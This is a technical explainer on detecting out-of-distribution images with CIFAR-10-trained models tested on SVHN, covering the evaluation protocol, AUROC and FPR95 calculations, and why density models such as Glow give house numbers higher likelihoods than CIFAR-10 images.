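# Distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN by model uncertainty

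## The two image sets and how a detector is scored on them

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of using a trained model's output to tell whether an input comes from the same source as the model's training data. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will put any picture into one of the ten, even if it shows something that was never in the training set. If the model also gives a usable estimate of its uncertainty, a larger system can hold such pictures back and pass them to a person. A common way to test these estimates is to train the model on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and check whether it is more uncertain about SVHN, a public set of small photographs of house numbers.

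Images from the same source as the training data, here CIFAR-10, are called in-distribution, and images from another source, here SVHN, are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An uncertainty score is a number given to each image that is higher when the image is less familiar to the model or the model's prediction is less certain. Papers usually summarize the results with one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image.

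### The images

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists ten classes with 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which might have counted as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has the other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class.

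The photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that groups at MIT and NYU gathered from the web (Krizhevsky, 2009, *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*). Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the labelled subset. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2021), the subset was originally meant for evaluating deep generative models, which learn what images look like without having to name what is in them. It became a classification benchmark later.

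SVHN (Street View House Numbers) dates from 2011. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, started from Google Street View images of urban areas in various countries. They ran an automatic detector over the images with its threshold set low, so as not to collect only the easy signs. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to discard the false alarms, which made up 99% of what the workers looked at, and transcribe the digits. This produced more than 600,000 labelled digits, with 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing, and 531,131 easier extras. OOD experiments normally use the test digits.

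SVHN has two versions, and only the cropped one is used here. Netzer and colleagues widened the box around each digit into a square and resized the square to 32 by 32 pixels. A box around a narrow digit such as a 1 has to grow sideways, so it can include part of the wall or the next digit. The original digits ranged from 9 to 403 pixels high, with a median of 28, so some crops are enlarged from very little detail and others are shrunk from sharp photographs. People still read about 98% of the test digits correctly.

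The pair is convenient because the images share a format, so a network built for CIFAR-10 accepts an SVHN crop without any change to its input layer. Both sets also have ten classes, but the matching numbering is a coincidence. Class 3 of CIFAR-10 is "cat" and is unrelated to the digit 3. No SVHN class appears in CIFAR-10, so every label that a CIFAR-10 classifier gives to a house number is wrong, however confident the classifier is.

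### The protocol

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describe the procedure in enough detail to follow it step by step. Their paper introduced a classifier called DUQ, but the steps are much the same for any model.

The first step is to train a network on CIFAR-10 alone. The 2020 paper used a ResNet-18, a standard image network of moderate size, and trained it for 75 passes through the training images with random flips and crops. The settings must also be chosen without SVHN. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that with access to SVHN, one could train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart, which would make the test trivial. They chose one setting by its accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images, and another by how well the uncertainty score separated correctly classified images from misclassified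 ones in that held-out set.

Another way to choose settings is to tune them on a third image set, separate from the training and final test sets. The same paper did this when it trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and used MNIST (handwritten digits) as the OOD set. The third set was NotMNIST, and the setting that worked best on it also worked best on MNIST. The paper warns against relying on this method in general, because it is hard to find a third set that resembles the data encountered in deployment.

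Second, freeze the model. Its weights no longer change, and neither do any statistics that it stored during training.

The third step is to run the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 26,032 SVHN test images through the frozen model and record one uncertainty score for each. The CIFAR-10 images must come from the test set because a network may well give lower uncertainty scores to photographs it trained on than to new ones, and using training images would mix that effect into the comparison.

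Fourth, compare the two lists of scores. Nobody gives the model a threshold, and it never learns which list an image belongs to.

Before an image enters a network, the code normally subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Those constants should come from the CIFAR-10 training images, and the SVHN images must get the same ones, because in deployment nobody knows which images come from elsewhere. If the two sets are preprocessed differently, part of the gap between their scores may come from the preprocessing, and this would not be visible in the final number.

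The other detail concerns batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each internal feature of the network using a mean and a variance. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of images. At test time it should use averages stored during training. If someone forgets to make the switch and feeds in SVHN a hundred images at a time, the layer computes its statistics from those hundred house numbers, and each image's score depends on the other 99. van Amersfoort and colleagues note that one image with clearly different activation statistics is enough to make the entire batch easy to detect, and that a real system would rarely receive a whole batch of unrelated OOD images. They say that skipping either precaution "makes the problem artificially simple". They state both rules for the FashionMNIST experiment and do not repeat them for CIFAR-10, but the same reasoning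 applies to any images. An unusually high AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN is a good reason to check these two lines of the code first.

### Turning a model's output into one score

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits, which can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z₁ to z₁₀ are the logits, the probability of class k is

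$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

and the ten probabilities sum to one. Adding the same constant to all ten logits changes nothing, because the factor cancels. The softmax therefore keeps the differences between logits and throws away their overall level.

The simplest uncertainty score uses only the largest of the ten, the maximum softmax probability. A high maximum means low uncertainty, so the score is one minus the maximum. Predictive entropy uses all ten:

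$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of the network's predicted distribution is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ 10 or about 3.32 bits, when all ten classes are equally likely. Entropy and the maximum softmax probability often agree, but not always. Suppose the network assigns one image 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, and assigns another 0.5 for cat with the other half spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. The maximum softmax probability is 0.5 for both images, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first and about 2.58 bits for the second.

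The cat-or-dog image helps illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which the literature on this test relies on heavily. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that more training data would not remove. CIFAR-10 has plenty of it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues remark that some of its cats and dogs cannot be told apart at 32 by 32 pixels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The standard example is a house number shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. A single network's softmax probabilities do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog can result from either a pet too blurred to identify or an image the network has no basis for classifying.

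With several networks, one can try to separate epistemic uncertainty from the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the usual formula, which is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. This difference is the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree. If one network is certain of "cat" and another is certain of "dog", the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each network's own entropy is 0, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. If both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero.

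The choice of score can change the AUROC a lot. Wang and colleagues computed six scores from the same predictions and averaged the results over six kinds of model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.766. The generalised Hartley measure, which treats the predictions as defining a set of plausible distributions and measures how unspecific that set is, had an AUROC of 0.830. An AUROC therefore describes a model together with a score, and a paper that reports one needs to name both.

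Density models are trained without labels. They learn a function p(x) that is meant to be large for images like the training images and small for others. The value of p(x) is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of all possible images, so it can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, although the total probability under the curve is still 1. For an image of 3,072 values, the densities become unmanageably large or small, so researchers use the logarithm, log p(x), called the log-likelihood. The natural uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely images. This score doesn't require classes, so it can't indicate whether a classifier's answer on an ordinary CIFAR-10 image is likely to be right.

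### The AUROC by hand

Write s(x) for the uncertainty score, x₁ to xₙ for the in-distribution images and y₁ to yₘ for the OOD images. The AUROC compares every image of one set with every image of the other:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[s(y_j) > s(x_i)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(y_j) = s(x_i)]\right)$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a pair in the right order adds one and a tie adds a half.

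Suppose that four CIFAR-10 images have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and four SVHN images have the scores 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The SVHN image at 0.15 scores higher than two of the CIFAR-10 images, the one at 0.40 scores higher than three, and those at 0.70 and 0.90 score higher than all four. So 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, or about 0.81.

The full test sets give 10,000 × 26,032 pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image, or about 260 million. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks about 13 million of them in the wrong order.

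The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. The curve plots the share of SVHN images flagged against the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged as the threshold falls. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states that the area under this curve equals the probability that an OOD input scores higher than an in-distribution one.

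The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all eight numbers in the example leaves it at 0.81, as would any other change that preserves their order. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that CIFAR-10 tends to look less familiar than SVHN, the reverse of the intended order. Changing the sign of every score would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but knowing that the sign needs changing requires having seen the OOD set, which the protocol forbids.

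The relative sizes of the two test sets do not affect the AUROC either, because it is an average over pairs, but they do affect other summaries. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also pooled both test sets, counted every answer on SVHN as an error, and plotted accuracy as they removed the most uncertain images. With no images removed, a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would have an accuracy of about 28%, since 10,000 of the 36,032 images are from CIFAR-10. A smaller SVHN sample would raise this starting accuracy without any change in the model.

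Many papers report a second figure, FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on which set counts as positive, so the reader has to check. Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector flags 95% of the OOD images. Under the opposite convention, it is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the in-distribution images.

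In the small example, each set has only four images, so a 95% true positive rate requires getting all four right. With SVHN as the positive set, catching all four SVHN images requires a threshold of 0.15, which also flags the CIFAR-10 images at 0.20 and 0.60, so the FPR95 is 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the positive set, accepting all four CIFAR-10 images requires a threshold of 0.60, which also accepts the SVHN images at 0.15 and 0.40, so the FPR95 is again 50%. The two values match only by coincidence. If the CIFAR-10 image at 0.60 were a very odd photograph that scored 0.95 instead, the FPR95 would stay at 50% with SVHN as the positive set but rise to 100% with CIFAR-10 as the positive set, because a threshold high enough to accept that photograph would also accept every SVHN image. The AUROC would drop to 11/16, or 0.69, under either convention, as long as the score changes sign along with the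 labels. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both papers chose the same positive set.

### How the pair became a standard test

Neither set was made for testing detectors. The pair's reputation for difficulty comes from a 2018 paper by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Two papers from Oxford then used the pair to test classifiers. The DUQ paper of 2020 listed it among "notable difficult" dataset pairs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a successor named DUE, called it "a notably difficult dataset pair". Both papers cite the 2018 result for this.

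The cited 2018 result may not apply here, because it was about density models, while DUQ and DUE are classifiers. In both Oxford papers, an ordinary softmax network already had an AUROC above 0.9 on the pair, so it had room to improve but did not have the order backwards. The 2020 paper also gives its own reasons for expecting difficulty, all of them about CIFAR-10: the images are noisy, some are ambiguous at this resolution, and the training set is small for its complexity, so a network easily overfits. All of these could raise the uncertainty on ordinary test images or make it less reliable, but none explains why house numbers in particular should be hard to detect.

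The pair is still in use. Wang and colleagues used it in 2026, with ten independent runs for each configuration. They explain that such tests persist because nobody has ground truth for epistemic uncertainty, so researchers judge the estimates by how well they serve some other task.

Paplhám and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as regret, the part of a predictor's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. They also dispute that OOD detection is a good substitute for measuring it. Computing regret requires the true probabilities of the labels for each image, but an ordinary dataset records only one label per image. For example, 60% of people might call a blurred photograph a cat and 40% a dog, while a network assigns a probability of 0.95 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog". Under the logarithmic loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label),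 the network's expected loss is about 1.23. The best possible prediction, 0.6 and 0.4, has an expected loss of about 0.67, so the regret is 0.56. But if the dataset records only the label "cat", the network's loss is 0.05 and the ideal prediction's is 0.51, so the worse predictor's loss is about a tenth of the better one's. The regret can't be calculated from that one label. By contrast, the source dataset is known for all 36,032 test images.

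## The likelihoods that density models assign to house numbers

### Why low density seemed a good warning sign

A density model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs should assign a low density to a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* before testing it. A classifier has probably seen too few examples in low-density regions to predict well there, so a system could refuse to classify any image whose density falls below a threshold. They trace the idea to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper on novelty detection.

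*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that no score can have a higher AUROC than in-distribution density if OOD images are spread evenly over the space of possible images, which is a strong assumption. The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, which says that the best score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of their densities. Here, that ratio is an image's OOD density divided by its in-distribution density. The OOD density isn't known in advance, but under this assumption it is the same everywhere, so ranking images from the highest ratio to the lowest is the same as ranking them from the lowest in-distribution density to the highest.

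House numbers are not spread uniformly over that space. An image drawn uniformly from it has an unrelated random value at every position and looks like television static. Likelihood does detect static. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reports an AUROC of 1.00 on uniform noise for a density model trained on CIFAR-10. The proof gives no such guarantee for photographs from another source.

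### How a flow computes a likelihood

Most of the 2018 measurements use Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow passes an image x through an invertible function f, which turns its 3,072 values into 3,072 new ones, written z. Training adjusts f so that the z of a training image looks like a draw from a standard Gaussian, with independent values that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Gaussian density has a simple formula, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a density for the image:

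$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part is the latent term. For a standard Gaussian, it depends only on the distance from z to the origin and increases as z gets closer. The second part is the volume term. The matrix ∂f/∂x holds the partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x.

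The volume term keeps the total probability at 1. For example, suppose x is a single number and f(x) = 2x. The point x = 0 maps to z = 0, where the Gaussian density is about 0.40. Since f doubles every length, the probability in a short interval around z = 0 comes from an interval half as long around x = 0, so the density at x = 0 is twice as high, about 0.80.

For 3,072 values, a general determinant would be slow to compute. Flows such as Glow avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and copies b unchanged. From b alone, neural networks compute a list of scales s(b) and a list of shifts t(b), and the layer replaces a with

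$$a' = e^{s(b)} \odot a + t(b)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Anyone who has the output also has b, so they can recompute the scales and shifts and recover a. The layer's contribution to the volume term is just the sum of the entries of s(b). Between coupling layers, Glow mixes the channels with an invertible matrix so that the same values are not copied every time.

### The measurement

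Nalisnick and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to train a version of Glow small enough for one GPU. It reached 3.46 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the original full-size Glow, so it was slightly weaker but still competent. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image divided by the number of its pixel values, 3,072, and lower values mean a more likely image. A model that gave equal probability to all 256 levels of every pixel value would score 8 on any image.

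| Images given to the CIFAR-10 Glow | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| SVHN, test | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| One constant grey | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| Random values | 15.773 | 48,455 |

SVHN images score 1.075 bits per dimension better than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 values, that is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the dataset the model was not trained on, which corresponds to a density ratio with almost a thousand digits. Overfitting cannot explain this gap. The CIFAR-10 test images score only 0.078 bits per dimension worse than the training images, and even the training images score almost one bit per dimension worse than SVHN.

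A second Glow, trained on SVHN, gives the SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model fits them worse, by 0.332 bits per dimension or about 1,000 bits per image. This gap is much smaller than the one between the two datasets under the CIFAR-10 model, which needs 3,300 fewer bits for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and it cannot be detected from the CIFAR-10 model's likelihood alone.

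A few extreme images could have raised the average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms, which show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihoods. Choi and colleagues independently found the same reversal with their own Glow models and reported an AUROC of 0.075, far below chance.

### Checks on the result

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the comparison with two different density models to check whether the problem was specific to Glow. PixelCNN predicts the pixel values one after another, each from the ones before it, and adds up the log-probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it, which yields only an approximate likelihood. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, as did RealNVP, an earlier flow model.

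An unlucky training run does not explain the result either. The team trained five Glows from different random starts and averaged their likelihoods, and the histogram hardly changed. They also tracked bits per dimension on both datasets during training, and the two curves never crossed, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

The reversal also occurs with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on FashionMNIST gives FashionMNIST test images 2.958 bits per dimension and the handwritten digits of MNIST 1.833. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, also assigns higher likelihood to house numbers than to portraits. The constant grey image in the table has the highest likelihood of all, although a useful detector should not treat it as the most typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

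The result depends on which dataset the model is trained on. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, it assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers, as one would hope. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that likelihood works well.

Comparing the two terms of the change-of-variables formula can help locate the source of the gap. In the ordinary Glow, the latent term is slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term is much higher for SVHN and outweighs this difference. The volume term therefore seems to cause the gap, so the team built a Glow in which that term could not vary. They removed the scales from the coupling layers and kept only the shifts. The channel-mixing matrices still change volumes, but by the same factor for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Because the volume term was constant,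 the difference had to come from the latent term, which had been higher for CIFAR-10 in the ordinary Glow.

The latent term behaves inconsistently even across ordinary Glows. Choi and colleagues describe the SVHN codes as lying closer to the origin than the CIFAR-10 codes, which would make SVHN's latent term higher. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the opposite. The two teams trained their models separately and with different settings. They agree on the total likelihood but not on how it divides into two terms, so I would not conclude much from the division alone.

 

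These checks make it unlikely that the reversal is an accident of one architecture, training run or laboratory. They give much less evidence about why it happens, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ in subject, colour, contrast and fine detail all at once, and comparing their average likelihoods cannot separate the effects of these differences. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models capture low-level statistics instead of what the pictures show, and they offer an argument based on the smaller variance of SVHN's pixels.

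### SVHN's two splits

The choice of SVHN images can also affect a likelihood comparison. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that SVHN's official training and test images do not seem to come from the same distribution. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of the features that a pretrained network computes for two sets of images. The distance was 3.3 between two separate samples of 10,000 training images, but 16.7 between a training sample and a test sample of the same size. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

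SVHN's test digits appear to be simpler than its training digits. A diffusion model and a VAE, both trained on the training digits, gave the test digits fewer bits per dimension. Models normally do slightly better on their training images, and these did too once Xiao and colleagues pooled the two splits, shuffled them and divided them again. The new split barely changed the classification loss, which may be why the mismatch between the original splits went unnoticed for twelve years.

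Nalisnick and colleagues used the test digits. Xiao and colleagues did not score the two splits with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but if such a model also favours the simpler digits, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension would be somewhat smaller on the training digits. The difference between the splits is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the gap between FashionMNIST and MNIST is about as large (1.125 bits per dimension) and involves no SVHN images. Still, likelihood results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same split.

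### Newer density models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models still put the two sets in the wrong order, even though image generators have improved a great deal since 2018.

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can turn this process into an invertible path between the noise and the image, then compute a likelihood much as for a flow, adding up the volume term along the path. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed such likelihoods for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. Their histogram again shows higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, though they give no AUROC for this comparison. When they modelled the feature vectors of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of the pixels, CIFAR-10 had the higher likelihoods.

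Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, provide the numbers. They used flow matching, a recent method that trains a network to move noise towards images along nearly straight paths, and computed the likelihood by following the path backwards. They trained one model on each of three image sets and tested it on the other two, with the CelebA portraits shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. These are the AUROCs of the plain likelihood:

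| Trained on | CIFAR-10 as OOD | SVHN as OOD | CelebA as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | – | 0.999 |
| CelebA | 0.728 | 0.179 | – |

The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN has a 95% confidence interval of 0.100 to 0.110, close to the 0.075 that Choi and colleagues measured with Glow eight years earlier. The asymmetry also remains, since the model trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Results on CelebA's portraits are less stable. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.756 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, but here it is at chance. Resizing may contribute, because Bomatter and colleagues warn that enlarging the smaller images, instead of shrinking the larger ones, introduces blur that can make detection trivial.

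The CIFAR-10 model also usually assigned higher likelihoods to blurred copies of CIFAR-10 photographs than to intact photographs, with an AUROC of 0.20. It assigned lower likelihoods to copies with added Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 1.00. The blurred copies show the same subjects as the originals, so a reversal can occur without a difference in subject.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, retrained Glow on CIFAR-10 and again found higher likelihoods for SVHN, as did Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. Lu and colleagues also ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by Glow's likelihood and compared this ranking with the one produced by each term of the likelihood formula. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for the latent term. The volume term therefore almost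 entirely determines how an ordinary Glow ranks CIFAR-10 images, but the constant-volume experiment remains the reason not to treat it as the root cause.

The photographs at the top of that order are smooth with plain backgrounds, and those at the bottom are busy and textured. Lu and colleagues found much the same order with PixelCNN++, iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel) and a diffusion model. The orders from the diffusion model and PixelCNN++ had a rank correlation of 0.89. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, not CIFAR-10, so the preference for smooth images is not specific to models trained on CIFAR-10. One exception was a density estimate built from DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, whose order was almost unrelated to those of the other three models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the small photographs to the much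 higher resolution that DINOv2 uses. They consider the reason for the general preference for smooth images an open problem.

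## Mathematical explanations of the reversed likelihoods

The published explanations of the reversal disagree mainly on whether a perfect density model of CIFAR-10 would still assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. If it would, better training cannot help, and a detector needs a different score. Otherwise, the models contain an error that does not show up in their likelihoods on CIFAR-10 test images.

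### Smaller pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues looked for conditions under which one set of images gets a higher average log-likelihood than another. They approximated log p(x) around a central image x₀ by a quadratic function, averaged it over SVHN and over CIFAR-10, and subtracted. The constant part cancels. The slope at x₀ matters only if the two sets have different average images, so it drops out if the averages are equal. This leaves

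$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}} - \Sigma_{\text{CIFAR}})\}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(x) at x₀, each Σ is a covariance matrix of the pixel values, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If log p(x) curves downwards in every direction from x₀, the dataset with the smaller spread has the higher average log p(x).

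For the constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers only shift values, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\alpha_1^2(61.9-49.6)+\alpha_2^2(59.2-52.7)+\alpha_3^2(68.1-53.6)\right]$$

Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and the α's depend on the weights of the channel-mixing matrices. The larger number in each bracket is CIFAR-10's pixel variance in one colour channel, and the smaller is SVHN's. Both are summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. All three differences are positive and squares cannot be negative, so SVHN gets the higher average whatever weights the model has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

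If the weights do not matter, it makes sense that averaging five Glows changed almost nothing and that the two likelihood curves never crossed during training. The formula also predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 under a model trained on SVHN, which fits the asymmetry between the two directions. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has higher pixel variance than CIFAR-10 or SVHN. A Glow trained on it also gave both sets higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own images, by a modest margin for CIFAR-10 and a wide one for SVHN.

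They then grayed the images by moving every pixel value towards mid-gray (128). This shrinks the variance without changing what the picture shows. The likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so lower contrast is enough to raise it. But graying also weakens edges and textures, so the test does not establish variance as the reason for SVHN's higher likelihood.

The derivation relies on several approximations. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude, and it is accurate only near x₀. The derivation treats the average images as equal, but they differ by up to almost 38 of the 256 pixel levels. The closed form covers only constant-volume flows, so it does not apply to the ordinary Glow that produced the main measurements. Even for constant-volume flows, it treats the shifts as constants, although a coupling layer computes them from the other half of its input. It also treats pixel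 values as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

Variance alone also seems too weak to produce the gap. The formula would be exact for a simple model that treats each pixel value as an independent Gaussian with CIFAR-10's variance, if the means are equal. Under that model, the variances above would make the average log-likelihood of house numbers about 385 bits higher than that of photographs, only about an eighth of the 3,300 bits measured with Glow. Most of the gap therefore seems to depend on how pixels vary together. Rearranging the pixels of every house number in the same way would leave the summed variances unchanged, but Glow seems very unlikely to still give the scrambled images high likelihoods.

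### Lower entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an exact identity. For images from any source Q and any model p,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log_2 p(x)] = H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

The left side is the average number of bits the model needs for an image from Q. H(Q) is the entropy of the source, the average number of bits under a model that matches Q exactly. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂ (q(x)/p(x)) over images from Q, where q is the density of Q. It is the average number of extra bits needed because the model does not match Q, and it is never negative.

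Glow's measurements give rough values for these terms. The CIFAR-10 model averages 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, which is the sum of SVHN's entropy and the divergence from SVHN to the model. The SVHN model averages 2.057 on the same data. Since no model can average fewer bits than the entropy, SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057, and the divergence is at least 0.332.

CIFAR-10 test images take 3.464 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, which is 1.407 more than house numbers take under the SVHN model. Encoding the house numbers with the CIFAR-10 model instead adds 0.332, which reduces the difference to the observed gap of 1.075. The figure of 1.407 only estimates the entropy difference, because neither model fits its training source perfectly. A better SVHN model would lower the upper bound on SVHN's entropy and raise the lower bound on the divergence by the same amount, so their sum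 would still be 2.389.

The identity holds for every model, so it cannot explain why the divergence from SVHN to the trained model is so small. Training minimises the divergence from CIFAR-10 to the model, which does not depend on SVHN. If a model gave SVHN images zero density, the divergence from SVHN to that model would be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it.

Kim and Yoon varied the entropy directly by training Glow on real images and using pure Gaussian noise with an adjustable standard deviation as the OOD set. As they increased the standard deviation, the AUROC approached 1 for every training set they tried. Doubling the standard deviation adds exactly one bit per dimension to the entropy of the noise, but it also changes how far the noise lies from the images the model has learned, so the divergence can change too. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that the divergence plays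 a part and leave a detector that accounts for it to future work.

Entropy also cannot explain which of two sets gets higher likelihoods when they are about equally complex. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on improving likelihood-based detectors, makes this point about the related explanation based on image complexity. In the identity, the entropies then cancel and only the divergences matter.

### Typical sets

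In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can lie far from almost all of its samples. A standard Gaussian over 3,072 values has its highest density at the origin. But the volume at a distance r from the origin grows like r to the power of 3,071, while the density shrinks like e to the power of −r²/2. Their product peaks at a radius of about 55. Almost all samples fall within three units of that radius, even though the log density is about 2,200 bits higher at the origin.

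*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives a discrete example, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 75 heads that practically every run produces one of them.

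The typical set consists of the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers lie in a region of high density outside this set, like the run of 100 heads. They therefore proposed flagging images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also built a detector on the observation that a model's typical set and its densest region may not coincide.

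A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns much higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to its own training photographs, so a typicality test could reject the house numbers as too likely. The 2019 paper reports that the test succeeded on many of the dataset pairs on which plain likelihood had failed. It also reports failures, and results on the same pair varied drastically between kinds of density model.

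Zhang and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind the test. The typical set is small and contains nearly all the probability, but other sets have both properties. Swapping one of its 75-head sequences for the run of 100 heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more probability, and the run of 100 heads would then count as normal. They see no reason to prefer the original set for detection.

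They also object to its assumption about the data. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution gives house numbers a positive density, the two sources overlap and no detector can separate them perfectly, though a small overlap would reduce the AUROC very little. Less obviously, the overlap also means that an inaccurate model can detect OOD images better than a perfect one.

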